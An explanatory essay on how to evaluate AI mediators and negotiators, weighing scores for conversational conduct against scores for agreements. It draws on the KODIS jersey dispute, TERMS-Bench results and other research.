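# Scoring the Conversation or the Agreement: How to Evaluate AI in Disputes and Negotiations

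## What an evaluator of a dispute can score

AI systems can mediate human conflicts or negotiate in them. As a mediator, a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) reads what two people in a quarrel write to each other and offers suggestions. As a negotiator, it bargains for one person against another person or that person's model. People who build or buy such a system can evaluate it with a process score or an outcome score. A process score is based on how the system conducted the conversation, such as whether it drew out what each side wanted or spoke up at the right moment. An outcome score measures whether the parties agreed, what the agreement is worth to them and whether it lasts.

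### Disputes, deals and the two roles

A dispute starts when one party makes a claim and the other rejects it, as when a customer demands a refund and the shop refuses. Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, contrast this with deal-making, in which two parties look for a gain that neither has yet. A buyer who dislikes one car dealer's price can drive to the next dealer, but the parties to a dispute already have a relationship, and at least one believes the other has done something wrong. Anger often brings a concession in deal-making, because the other side takes it as a sign that a limit is near, but in a dispute it tends to bring more anger. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025), in *KODIS*, compared a large set of role-played disputes with an earlier set of deal-making chats. About 18% of the disputes ended in an impasse, with one side walking away,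 against 3.5% of the deal-making chats.

When an AI negotiates a sale, an evaluator can score the seller's outcome by the price, with little need to read the conversation. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees and closed 186 deals in the market whose deals counted. The company also ran parallel versions in which a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, represented some of the employees. The same owner's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5 was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was.

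A mediator's success is harder to score. A mediator is a neutral third party who helps disputants reach their own agreement, and under the United Nations convention on settlements that result from mediation, the mediator has no authority to impose a solution. Under the *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Bar Association, American Arbitration Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, a mediator also must not undermine the parties' free choice for the sake of a higher settlement rate, and should not take a fee that depends on the result. A negotiator, by contrast, openly takes a side. Under the rules for lawyers that the Kansas Courts publish, a negotiating lawyer "seeks a result advantageous to the client", within the requirements of honest dealing.

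Process scores also depend on the AI's role, because the same move can be good conduct in one role and bad conduct in another. Under the American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* (2025), a lawyer for one party may play down the client's willingness to compromise and hide the client's bottom line. A lawyer acting as mediator may not tell a party "this is the best offer the opposing party will make" while knowing that to be false. The committee reasons that people expect some bluffing from an opponent and discount it, but have no reason to be on guard against a neutral mediator. The opinion is advice on how to read model rules for lawyers and does not deal with software, though the reasoning seems to carry over. An AI mediator that overstates how firm an offer is has failed at its job, while the seller's own AI may be doing its job well when it writes the same sentence.

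### The jersey dispute

KODIS supplies a case small enough to work through by hand. Hale and colleagues built the corpus (short for KObe DISpute) from online chats among 4,061 participants from more than 75 countries, some of whom chatted with GPT-4 when no human partner turned up. They worked with an expert on dispute resolution to write a scenario intended to make people angry.

In the role-play, a buyer pays $75 for a replica Kobe Bryant championship jersey for a terminally ill nephew. The jersey that arrives is for a player the buyer has never heard of, and the seller refuses a refund. According to the buyer's instructions, the website clearly advertised a Bryant jersey and the seller has since edited the page. According to the seller's instructions, the listing clearly offered a Los Angeles Lakers jersey with no particular player, all sales were final, and the buyer has had trouble with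 another seller before. Each has posted a nasty review of the other. Both players therefore start the chat believing the other is lying, as people do in many real disputes.

The buyer and seller have four issues to settle. The refund can be full, partial or nil, each of the two reviews can stay up or come down, and either side can apologise. Before the chat starts, each participant divides 100 points among the issues according to how much they matter. The weights below come from *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), which later added mediators to the same scenario. In that experiment, GPT-4o played the buyer with fixed weights that the researchers took from the KODIS averages. The seller's weights are averages over people who played the seller.

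| Issue | The buyer wants | Buyer's weight | The seller wants | Seller's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | a full refund | 57 | no refund | 38.9 |
| Seller's review of the buyer | withdrawn | 16 | kept | 15.7 |
| Buyer's review of the seller | kept | 14 | withdrawn | 30.3 |
| Apology | one from the seller | 13 | one from the buyer | 15.1 |

A party's points are the sum, over the four issues, of weight times level achieved:

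U_a = Σ_i ( w_i,a × ℓ_i,a )

Here w_i,a is the weight that party *a* gave to issue *i*, and ℓ_i,a is the level that *a* achieved on it, from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. A partial refund counts as 0.5 for both sides, and every other result counts as either 0 or 1.

Suppose the buyer and seller settle on a partial refund, with both reviews left up and no apologies. The buyer gets half of 57 plus 14 for keeping her review, or 42.5 points. The seller gets half of 38.9 plus 15.7, or 35.15. If they agree instead on a full refund, with both reviews withdrawn and an apology from the buyer, the buyer gets 57 + 16 = 73 and the seller gets 30.3 + 15.1 = 45.4. Both do better, so the second agreement is a Pareto improvement on the first, meaning that at least one party is better off and neither is worse off. The seller loses 19.45 points by giving up the other half of the refund but gains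 29.7 on the reviews and the apology. Negotiation researchers call this a trade-off, or logrolling, in which a party gives way on something that matters less to it in return for something that matters more.

The same arithmetic covers any other ending.

| How the dispute ends | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial refund, both reviews kept, no apology | 42.5 | 35.15 | 77.65 |
| Partial refund, both reviews withdrawn, no apology | 44.5 | 49.75 | 94.25 |
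| Full refund, both reviews withdrawn, buyer apologises | 73 | 45.4 | 118.4 |
| Full refund, both reviews withdrawn, both apologise | 86 | 45.4 | 131.4 |
| Full refund, both reviews kept, no apology | 71 | 15.7 | 86.7 |
| No refund, both reviews kept, no apology | 14 | 54.6 | 68.6 |
| Impasse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Which of these is the good result depends on whom the AI works for. The last column holds the joint gains, the total value of an agreement to all parties by their own preferences, and a mediator's evaluator would naturally look there and prefer 118.4 to 94.25. The seller's own agent should want the 94.25 deal, because it leaves the seller with 49.75 points instead of 45.4. Securing a larger share for one's own side is value claiming, and it is part of what the seller's agent is for. (Hale and Gratch paid their human mediators a bonus that grew with the share of the possible joint value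 the disputants realised. It is a sensible incentive in an experiment, and one that a practising mediator following the 2005 standards should turn down.)

The bottom row is somewhat doubtful because it reflects a choice by Hale and Gratch, who paid nobody a bonus after a walk-away and coded it as zero points for each side. In the original KODIS, an impasse still paid each participant $0.70 out of a possible $3, the equivalent of about 23 points. That payment sets a participant's reservation value, the worst deal a party would still prefer to no deal. In the fifth row, the seller gives a full refund and gets nothing in return. A seller with these weights gets 15.7 points, so he would have earned more by walking away under the KODIS payments, yet the settlement counts as a success when an impasse is worth zero.

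Scoring an impasse as zero is even stranger within the story of the dispute. A seller who walks away has paid no refund and still has his review up. Those are the terms of the sixth row, which earn him 54.6 points if both sides agree to them, yet he scores zero for reaching the same outcome without an agreement. Coding an impasse as zero makes almost any settlement look good, so much of an average score across disputes may come from this convention.

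The weights are somewhat unstable too. When Hale and Gratch asked participants to state their preferences again after the dispute, the new ranking correlated only moderately with the old one (an average of 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement). This kind of outcome score measures success against what people wanted before the dispute, and some of them seem to have changed their minds during it.

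Some disputes leave more room for trades than others. Integrative potential is the name for how far the parties' priorities differ, and so for how much they can gain by trading across issues. Both KODIS and the later experiment compute it as one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of weights:

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (‖b‖ ‖s‖)

where **b** and **s** are the buyer's and the seller's weights in the same order of issues. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers. If the buyer cares only about the refund and the seller only about the buyer's review, the similarity is 0 and the potential is 1, since each can have everything. Two parties with identical priorities have a potential of 0. For the weights in the table, the products sum to 3,089, the two lengths multiply to about 3,353, and the potential comes out at roughly 0.08.

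A low figure means that the parties rank the issues alike, but they can still gain together from a good agreement. Among the agreements above, the total runs from 68.6 to 131.4. The figure misses some of this potential gain partly because the formula for integrative potential treats apologies like any contested issue, although both sides can receive one and giving one loses no points. The averages also hide wide differences in how sellers spread their points. A hypothetical seller who put 70 points on the buyer's review and 10 on each of the other issues would raise the figure to 0.59, and would get 80 points from the deal that gives the average seller 45.4.

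### The same dispute, scored twice

Points and impasses describe how a dispute ended. Hale and colleagues also measured what came before, by asking participants which tactics each side had used, such as sharing preferences or expressing frustration, and by testing whether each had understood what the other wanted. They asked about subjective value as well, meaning how people felt afterwards about the terms, themselves, the process and the relationship. A process score can use any of these measures, or a reader's ratings of the transcript.

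A crude scoring system would add one mark for every courteous message, subtract one for every message containing an insult, an accusation or a threat, and ignore the rest. We can apply it to two imagined conversations between the buyer and the seller.

In one conversation, the buyer writes that she is sorry things have become so unpleasant and hopes they can sort it out. The seller thanks her for her patience. She politely asks whether he would consider giving some of the money back, and he says he would be glad to meet her halfway. She thanks him, calls that very fair, and suggests they leave the reviews alone to avoid reopening the argument. He agrees and sends his best wishes to her nephew.

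In the other, the buyer calls the seller a cheat who changed the listing after she had paid, and demands a full refund. He calls her a liar and says her review is driving away customers every day it stays up. She offers to take it down if he refunds her in full and removes his own review. He refuses unless she apologizes for the word "crook". She gives him a formal apology but adds that his shop is still a disgrace. He accepts the terms and warns her that he will report her to the site if she ever orders from him again.

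The polite conversation scores 6 out of 6 for manners. It ends in the partial refund with both reviews still up, which is worth 42.5 points to the buyer and 35.15 to the seller. The rude conversation scores minus 4 for manners but ends better for both people, with the full refund, both reviews withdrawn and the apology, which is worth 73 points to the buyer and 45.4 to the seller.

The rude conversation included disclosure, which the polite one lacked. Disclosure means telling the other side or the mediator about one's interests, priorities or limits. In the middle of an insult, the seller let slip how badly the review was hurting him, and the buyer built her offer on that. An evaluator who counted disclosures and ignored manners would have ranked the rude conversation higher, in line with the points. So whether "good process" goes with good results may depend heavily on what the evaluator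 scores.

Process and outcome scores can differ in practice, not only in made-up conversations. Hale and Gratch print part of a dispute in which a human mediator asks the seller to consider a refund if the buyer returns the jersey. The suggestion is sensible and well timed. The seller immediately agrees to a full refund, and the buyer agrees to the return. But they then argue over who should apologise, and the buyer walks away. The suggestion would raise the mediator's mark on most process scores, but the outcome score is zero.

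A similar pattern appears when whole models are compared. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) had four language models play both sides of the jersey dispute, 250 times each, and reported the style of the conversations separately from the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's dialogues contained the most anger and almost never ended in a walk-away. Gemini 2.0 Flash's dialogues were less angry, but 53% of them ended in one. An evaluator who ranked these two models by how calmly they argued would therefore have preferred the one that failed to settle more often. All four models now have successors, and four are too few to support much generalisation, since models differ in many ways besides how angry their dialogues are.

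KODIS suggests that, among people, anger in the conversation is linked to whether a dispute ends in agreement. Hale and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the anger in each message (a language model in this role is called an LLM judge). In disputes that ended in an impasse, sellers answered the buyer's anger with anger of their own, and the buyer then grew angrier. In disputes that settled, sellers mostly did not return the buyer's anger. The comparison doesn't show whether calmer pairs also reached better terms. The link is also only a correlation, so anger may not have caused the impasses. Two people who were never going to agree would probably both lose their tempers and walk away, and calming them probably wouldn't change the result.

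A process score is a useful guide to results only if it predicts them, for AI systems as well as for people. When an AI conducts the conversation better, the people it serves must also tend to end up with a better agreement.

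## The case for scoring the agreement

If a process score matters only because it predicts results, it is simplest to score the results directly. People in a dispute want it settled. The buyer in the jersey dispute wants her money back and the seller's review removed, and a well-run conversation that achieved neither would do her little good.

An evaluator can also score an agreement without judging anyone's manner, using only the terms and each party's own account of what those terms are worth. Someone scoring a conversation has to decide whether a blunt refusal was rude or usefully clear, and sensible people will disagree about that.

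Different styles can also reach similarly good deals, so a score for style may penalise a negotiator for using an unfamiliar one. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five models haggled with one another over secondhand and retail goods. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price and then conceded quickly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro opened at about twice its lowest price and conceded slowly. In the deals they closed, o3 kept 77% of the available value and Gemini 73%. A checklist that rewarded modest openings and slow concessions would have scored Gemini well above o3.

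### Why the agreement rate is not enough

The crudest outcome score is the share of negotiations that end in agreement. Suppose a buyer will pay at most $80 for a bicycle and the seller will take no less than $100. These limits are their reservation values, and no price satisfies both. An AI that gets them to agree on $90 has produced a false agreement, which is a deal made when the right result was no deal. Each of them is $10 worse off, but the AI's agreement rate has gone up.

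Agreement rates are also too easy to raise when a deal does make sense. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested a short script that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with every offer. It closed 99.9% of the possible deals, matching the best language model tested. But it captured only 39% of the value on offer, while the strongest model captured 69%.

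### TERMS-Bench

Those figures come from TERMS-Bench, a test that Zhang and colleagues built to find out what agreement rates don't show. A language model haggles over a single price, as buyer or seller, for up to ten rounds. Its opponent is a program with a hidden reservation value, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). The program applies formulas to these traits and the recent offers to decide whether to accept, walk away or make a counter-offer. It is more likely to accept when the price is favorable, its urgency is high or the deadline is close, and it never accepts a price beyond its reservation value. GPT-5.2 writes the program's messages but doesn't set its prices or make its decisions.

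The researchers wrote the opponent, so they know what it would have accepted. They ran all thirteen models through the same 1,800 negotiations. In two thirds of these, the two sides' price limits overlapped, and in half of those the opponent was under extra time pressure. In the remaining third, no price could suit both sides. The opponent had one of six temperaments, which differed in how strongly it reacted to the model's offers and whether its wording revealed its stance. One was erratic and another was openly hostile.

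The main score is the value the model captures, as a share of the gap between the two limits:

value captured = average of ( u_i / Δ_i ), over all negotiations where a deal is possible

Here u_i is the model's gain in negotiation *i*, and Δ_i is the buyer's limit minus the seller's. If the seller's limit is $80, the buyer's limit is $120 and they settle at $90, the buyer's AI gains $30 of a possible $40 and scores 0.75. No agreement scores zero. The overall score therefore equals the agreement rate multiplied by the average score on completed deals, and an evaluator can compare these two factors to see whether a weak negotiator loses deals or gives too much away in them.

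No negotiator could expect to score 1, because the opponent resists. To set a realistic ceiling, Zhang and colleagues computed how well an ideal player would do. This player knows the program's formulas but not its hidden traits. It revises its probabilities for those traits as offers come in, and works backwards from the final round to find the best move at each point. It is ideal only against this program, and the researchers don't present it as a model of how to bargain with people.

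The remaining measures cover mistakes. One is the rate of false agreement in negotiations where no deal was possible. Another is belief error. The model states its guesses about the opponent's limit, urgency and stance during the negotiation, and the score averages how far off they are. The last is the share of negotiations in which the model broke a serious rule, for instance by offering a price worse than its own limit.

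| Negotiator | Value captured | Possible deals closed | Value per deal | Share of ideal player's result | False agreements | Belief error | Serious violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.694 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 76.3% | 0% | 0.222 | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.686 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 76.8% | 0% | 0.218 | 1.33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.606 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 66.6% | 0% | 0.228 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.604 | 98.2% | 0.614 | 67.7% | 0.17% | 0.237 | 2.06% |
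| Grok 4.20 | 0.601 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 65.9% | 0% | 0.212 | 1.50% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.522 | 99.9% | 0.523 | 56.6% | 0% | 0.247 | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.189 | 52.2% | 0.363 | 22.2% | 0% | 0.251 | 0% |
| Script conceding 30% | 0.387 | 99.9% | 0.387 | 42.7% | 0% | none stated | 0% |

Twelve of the thirteen models closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so the agreement rate barely separates them. Doubao closed the most deals but ranked second to last on value. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1 scored almost the same, although GLM lost more deals, because it got more value from the ones it closed.

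The gaps look larger when measured in money. In 192 simulated purchases for resale, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, while the best of the simple scripts earned $48,776. GPT-4o-mini lost money on about a third of the deals it closed, and an agreement rate would count those losing deals as successes. The ranking stayed fairly similar when the researchers replaced their invented prices with those of 831 Amazon products (a rank correlation of 0.90 across eleven models).

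One of the better arguments for scoring the agreement is that how accurately a model read the other side was only weakly related to how much value it captured. An evaluator who scored the accuracy of beliefs would have put Grok 4.20 first, though it came ninth on value. Across the thirteen models, the correlation between belief error and value captured works out at only about −0.3. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for the opponent's traits, it closed 1% of the gap to the ideal player, but it closed the whole gap and more when they told it the traits outright. So knowledge of the opponent can help, but somewhat better guesses helped very little in this test.

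All thirteen models captured less value when the opponent's wording revealed its stance than when the wording was neutral. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to models conceding too much to warm opponents and handling pushy ones badly.

False agreements were very rare. Qwen3.6-Plus made one in 600 negotiations and the other models made none, though this was partly due to the opponent and not only to the models' discipline. GLM-5.1 sometimes offered prices worse than its own limit when no deal was possible. In the bicycle example, this would be a buyer with a limit of $80 bidding $85 to a seller who needs $100. The seller refuses, so the outcome looks sensible, and only the measure of rule-breaking shows the mistake.

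That measure and belief error both assess conduct during the negotiation, so TERMS-Bench doesn't score outcomes alone. Zhang and colleagues criticise tests that report only final results for not revealing why a model did badly. Their benchmark makes a strong case for scoring value instead of agreement, but a weaker one for ignoring the conversation. It also covers only haggling over one price, where each dollar gained by one side is a dollar lost by the other. That suits an AI that negotiates for one party, but not a mediator looking for joint gains, since haggling over a single price offers none.

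### Keeping offers apart from talk

In TERMS-Bench, one side is always a program. Bergemann and colleagues instead let models bargain with each other. If a seller writes that similar bikes go for $120, that could be an offer, a hint or a remark about the market. To avoid this ambiguity, their models make offers through one command, accept or reject through another, and chat through a third. Only the first two are binding, so a computer can work out each side's gain by subtraction, without an LLM judge to interpret the chat.

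An audit in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) shows that the difficulty is real. The researchers had copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, negotiate in free text over how to divide goods, and used software to look for an acceptance. The software recorded three failures in 30 negotiations. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that two of the three were agreements the software had missed because of their wording or layout. An earlier version of the software had put the success rate at 70%, when the true rate was probably nearer 97%. Errors of that size could easily reverse a ranking of models.

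Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations among o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, all since succeeded by newer models. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. For 200 of the products, no price could suit both sides. o3 had the highest share of the value and the highest agreement rate in both roles, so its better terms did not come with fewer deals. Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the fastest and was lowest on both measures, getting 24% of the value and closing 86% of the possible deals.

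False agreements were more common here than in TERMS-Bench, and they depended heavily on which model was the buyer. With o3 as the buyer and no sensible deal available, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 11.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5%. With any other model as the buyer, the average rate was 0.4% or less. False agreements may therefore be nearly absent from TERMS-Bench partly because its opponent doesn't press as hard as o3, and partly because the models are newer.

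These bad sales raised o3's average gain, so an evaluator scoring it as a buyer would see nothing wrong. But a mediator who oversaw them would have failed one of the parties. An even split doesn't prove that a mediator did well either. In Albayaydh and Zhao's task, each side valued one of two goods twice as highly as the other good, and the two sides had different favourites. Splitting both goods equally yields 300 points in total, while giving each side its favourite yields 400.

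### When preferences move

All of this assumes the evaluator knows what the parties want. In the bargaining tests, the researchers assign the limits, but real people have to state their own preferences, and these shift. Hale and Gratch found an average correlation of 0.58 between people's rankings of four issues before and after the jersey dispute. That is low for a list of four, since a person who swaps their first and second priorities, and also their third and fourth, has a correlation of 0.6.

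A change of that size can alter which deal scores higher. By his original weights, the average seller preferred a partial refund with both reviews withdrawn (49.75 points) to a full refund with both reviews withdrawn and an apology from the buyer (45.4). If he makes those two swaps, the buyer's review carries 38.9 points, the refund 30.3, the apology 15.7 and his own review 15.1. The partial-refund deal is then worth 54.05 points and the full-refund deal 54.6, so an agent that saved him half the refund would have got him a slightly worse deal.

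Some of the movement may come from carelessness in dividing up 100 points, or from people talking themselves into wanting what they got. But even if all of it is genuine, it doesn't favour process scores much, because an evaluator who marks an AI on how well it drew out the parties' interests also has to know what those interests were and when the parties held them.

A better reply is to ask the parties again after the deal. The negotiation theorist Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985 that once two parties have agreed, a neutral third party should look for terms that both would like better. The original deal would stand unless both accepted the change. Early software for doing this relied on preferences that people had stated before they negotiated, and it did poorly. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) describes a 1997 study in which only three of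 fourteen pairs with an improvable deal improved it. Participants said their preferences had changed in the meantime, which made the suggestions unattractive.

In a study by Yang and Nyarko, 344 participants negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In one of two randomly assigned groups, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately after the deal and drafted a replacement agreement, which both sides accepted 87% of the time. That group was also more satisfied with the final agreement than the other group, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale.

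An evaluator could turn this into an outcome score that needs no weights. If both parties willingly trade their agreement for another, the first one left value unclaimed, judged by their current preferences. The measure is imperfect because people tend to favor terms from a neutral source over the same terms from an opponent. The improvement on the older software could have several causes, because GPT-4.1 also spared the parties a second round of haggling.

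### Hollow agreements

People sometimes accept terms they don't like. Chen, Li and colleagues report something similar among simulated parties in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. Their simulation, AgentMediation, had language models, mainly DeepSeek-V3, play the parties and the mediator in 330 civil disputes from a database released by China's Supreme People's Court. A mediation succeeded if every party accepted the final proposal. The parties also rated their satisfaction from 0 to 100, and an LLM judge used the same scale to rate how far they had converged and how likely the dispute was to end up in court.

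| How all parties behave | Success rate | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assigned style | 82% | 54.77 | 70.96 | 24.00 |
| Accommodating | 97% | 53.35 | 75.50 | 16.75 |
| Collaborating | 99% | 61.10 | 76.25 | 19.00 |
| Competing | 11% | 35.00 | 33.00 | 64.00 |

Accommodating parties, who put the other side's interests ahead of their own, agreed far more often than parties with no assigned style but were slightly less satisfied. Chen and colleagues call this "surface-level consensus" and suggest that such settlements may not hold up well over time. In the paper's 2025 preprint, they add that they repeated key experiments with another model, GLM-4-Plus, and saw consistent trends.

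The worry is reasonable, but this is thin evidence for it. The simulation involved no human disputants, and the satisfaction ratings came from models instructed to put themselves second. The accommodating parties also had the lowest litigation risk, which does not suggest that their settlements were about to fall apart. The LLM judge agreed with legal experts less on satisfaction than on any other measure (0.358, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the experts agreed with one another no better (0.344).

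Hollow agreements are a serious problem for an evaluator who counts only settlements, but less so for one who uses a fuller outcome score. A party who gives up what she most wanted will score low, much as Gemini 2.5 Flash did as a buyer. The evaluator can also check later whether the settlement lasted.

### One result says little

A mediator's result in a single case depends partly on how close the two people already were to agreeing, so a poor mediator can do better than a skilled one by luck. TERMS-Bench gives a sense of how much luck is involved. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.694, with a margin of error of 0.014, over the 1,200 negotiations where a deal was possible. This implies that its score in a single negotiation typically differed from that average by about 0.25, which is more than the gap between Claude and Doubao. An evaluator would need roughly 400 separate negotiations for each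 model to tell Claude Opus 4.6 from Opus 4.7, which scored 0.660.

A simulator can supply those numbers cheaply and give every model the same opponents, which studies with people rarely can. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, 47% of 55 disputes ended in an impasse with an AI mediator (GPT-5, with a smaller version deciding when to step in), compared with 58% of 50 disputes with an untrained human mediator. An eleven-point difference would matter a great deal to a court or an online marketplace, but with so few disputes it could easily be due to chance.

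Even a long run of good results can hide a weakness if the cases are too easy. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best policy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. The item was worth 90 to one bidder, 65 to another and 40 to the third. The bidder who valued it at 90 won all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout and all 30 with Llama 3.1 8B. But Scout's winning bid was always exactly 90, while the smaller model's ranged from 75 to 100 and was exactly 90 only once. A bid of 75 would have lost to a rival who valued the item at 80. An evaluator could discover this weakness from results alone by adding rivals with closer valuations, but she would have to think of adding them.

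## The case for scoring the conversation

The smaller model's weakness happened not to show in the results of those auctions, but an evaluator who read the bids would have spotted it without having to invent tougher rivals.

Results are even less informative in a dispute, because so much is outside the mediator's control. An AI mediator controls only what it writes and when, not how stubborn the parties are, what happened between them, or whether the seller is in a bad mood that day. Scoring it on the settlement means crediting or blaming it for other people's decisions. The more freely the parties decide, as they should in mediation, the less we can infer about the mediator from their decision.

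Evaluators can also tell two mediators apart with far fewer disputes if they score the process instead of the outcome. Across 105 disputes in Hale and Gratch's experiment, the eleven-point gap in impasse rates between AI and human mediators could easily have been due to chance. The gap in conduct was much clearer. GPT-5 suggested a trade-off after 38% of the disputants' messages on average, compared with 7% for the untrained human mediators. Each dispute has one outcome but gives the mediator many chances to act, so it provides more data on conduct than on outcomes. The extra precision is useful only if suggesting trade-offs does some good.

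A process score can also show where a conversation went wrong. In the dispute that Hale and Gratch print, the buyer walked away after a quarrel over apologies. The mediator could have stepped in when the seller demanded an apology and again when the buyer refused, but stayed silent both times. The outcome score of zero doesn't help anyone improve the mediator. A process score could mark the two silences as missed chances, though a message might not have saved the deal.

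Finally, the result may be late, private or unknown. Della Noce, Antes and Saul (2004), in *Identifying Practice Competence in Transformative Mediators*, describe a test for human mediators that needs only half an hour of video, which can come from a role-play. The assessor doesn't need to know how the session turned out. A process score used this way is often a surrogate measure, which stands in for the result people care about because it is quicker or easier to obtain.

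The confidentiality of settlement terms is a weaker argument for scoring the conversation than it seems, because the conversation is often just as private. Tan, Westermann and colleagues (2024) wrote their own disputes for *Robots in the Middle* because real ones contain sensitive information and are hard to get. The argument works best for a company that runs an AI mediator and keeps the transcripts but never hears from the parties again.

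### How to code a conversation

To score a conversation consistently, researchers usually code it first. They cut the transcript into units, give each unit a label from a fixed list, and check that two people working separately choose the same labels.

In *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts*, Friedman, Cho and colleagues (2024) describe three possible units for labelling a transcript. A speaking turn is easy to identify, but one turn may contain an insult, an offer and a question. A thought unit contains a single idea and is easier to label, but dividing a transcript into thought units takes people almost as long as labelling it. A sentence is a compromise, but its boundaries depend on where the transcriber put the full stops.

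The choice of list matters at least as much. In *Talking it through*, Adair and Loewenstein (2013) imagine a negotiator who answers a threat by shouting that she has plenty of other options. One scheme would label this a rejection followed by a threat, and another a defence followed by an attack. A third would combine it with the threat that provoked it and record a single exchange of threats. A researcher interested in emotion might ignore the words and code the shouting.

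*NegotiAct* (Jäckel, Hüffmeier and colleagues, 2024) combines 89 earlier schemes into one list of 47 codes, and each unit gets only one code. The codes cover information, offers, persuasion, emotion and relationships, unethical behaviour and the running of the discussion, with a few others for things like interruptions. On 18 videotaped negotiations, the coders' agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

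Some of these codes can't be applied from a transcript alone. Friedman and colleagues dropped lying, for example, because a coder can't recognise a lie without knowing the facts. In the jersey dispute, even the players' instructions wouldn't settle whether a player was lying, because they contradict each other about what the listing said.

For a mediator, a useful code is asking for priority-related information, meaning what matters more to someone. A separate code covers asking for positional information, meaning what someone demands or would accept. Asking for substantiation means asking someone to back up a claim. Active listening covers replies that show a speaker has been heard, such as paraphrasing the speaker's point. A procedural suggestion is about how to run the discussion, for instance which issue to take first. Hale and Gratch added a code for suggesting a trade-off when they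 adapted NegotiAct to mediators' messages.

Here is an invented stretch of the jersey dispute, cut into thought units.

| Unit | What happens | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer accuses the seller of changing the listing | Criticism |
| 2 | She demands all her money back | Providing positional information |
| 3 | The mediator asks whether she can show what the page said | Asking for substantiation |
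| 4 | The buyer says her order confirmation mentions Kobe Bryant | Substantiation |
| 5 | The seller replies that the confirmation proves nothing | Rejecting substantiation |
| 6 | He adds that he is tired of people calling him a crook | Negative affective reaction |
| 7 | The mediator says he seems hurt by the accusation | Active listening |
| 8 | The mediator asks whether the refund or the buyer's review matters more to him | Asking for priority-related information |
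| 9 | The seller says the review does, because it is losing him customers | Providing priority-related information |
| 10 | The mediator proposes settling the money and reviews before the apologies | Procedural suggestion |
| 11 | The buyer says she is sick of the whole business | Negative affective reaction |
| 12 | The mediator asks whether she would withdraw her review in return for a full refund | Suggesting a trade-off |
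| 13 | The buyer says she would | Accepting offer |

Some of these labels are judgement calls. The last fits only loosely, because the buyer is accepting the mediator's idea and the seller hasn't offered anything yet. NegotiAct is a scheme for negotiators, so it doesn't always fit a mediated conversation neatly.

### From codes to a score

The simplest way to score a mediator is to count moves such as suggesting a trade-off or asking about priorities. The mediator in the table does each of these once. Counts rise with the length of the conversation, so a mediator who lets an argument drag on could score higher than one who helps settle it in five minutes.

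Hale and Gratch avoid this by measuring the share of opportunities the mediator takes. The mediator could write after any message from a disputant, so each of those messages counts as an opportunity. The table contains six such messages (units 1 and 2 form one message, as do units 5 and 6). One trade-off suggestion in six opportunities gives a score of 17%, above the novices' 7% and below GPT-5's 38%.

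But a higher share isn't always better. A mediator who proposed a trade after every message would score 100%, and both people would probably leave. The share also doesn't measure how good the trade-off suggestions are. Hale and Gratch's examples include a novice's remark that, without a refund, "something else will have to be given up", and a message from GPT-5 that set out two complete packages of refunds, apologies and reviews. Both messages get the same credit, so the gap in concrete proposals may have been even wider than the gap in scores.

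A low share isn't always a fault either. Neither kind of mediator asked about priorities at more than a tenth of opportunities. Both could already see how many points each party had put on each issue, so a scorecard with a mark for asking would have penalised them for leaving out a question they had little reason to ask.

Totals across codes are even harder to compare. Hale and Gratch labelled whole messages and allowed several codes per message. GPT-5 averaged 3.12 codes per message and the novices 1.07, so adding up the codes would have given GPT-5 about three times as much credit per message, perhaps partly for writing longer messages.

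A sequence score covers both a move and the reply to it. Adair and Loewenstein call a sequence reciprocal when the reply matches the move, as when one side reveals a priority and the other side does too. In a complementary sequence, the reply is a different move in the same spirit, as when one side reveals a priority and the other points out a shared interest. In a structural sequence, one side cooperates and the other competes, as when one side reveals a priority and the other responds with a threat. In the invented exchange, the mediator's question in unit 8 gets a useful answer in unit 9. A count would give the question the same credit if the seller had ignored it.

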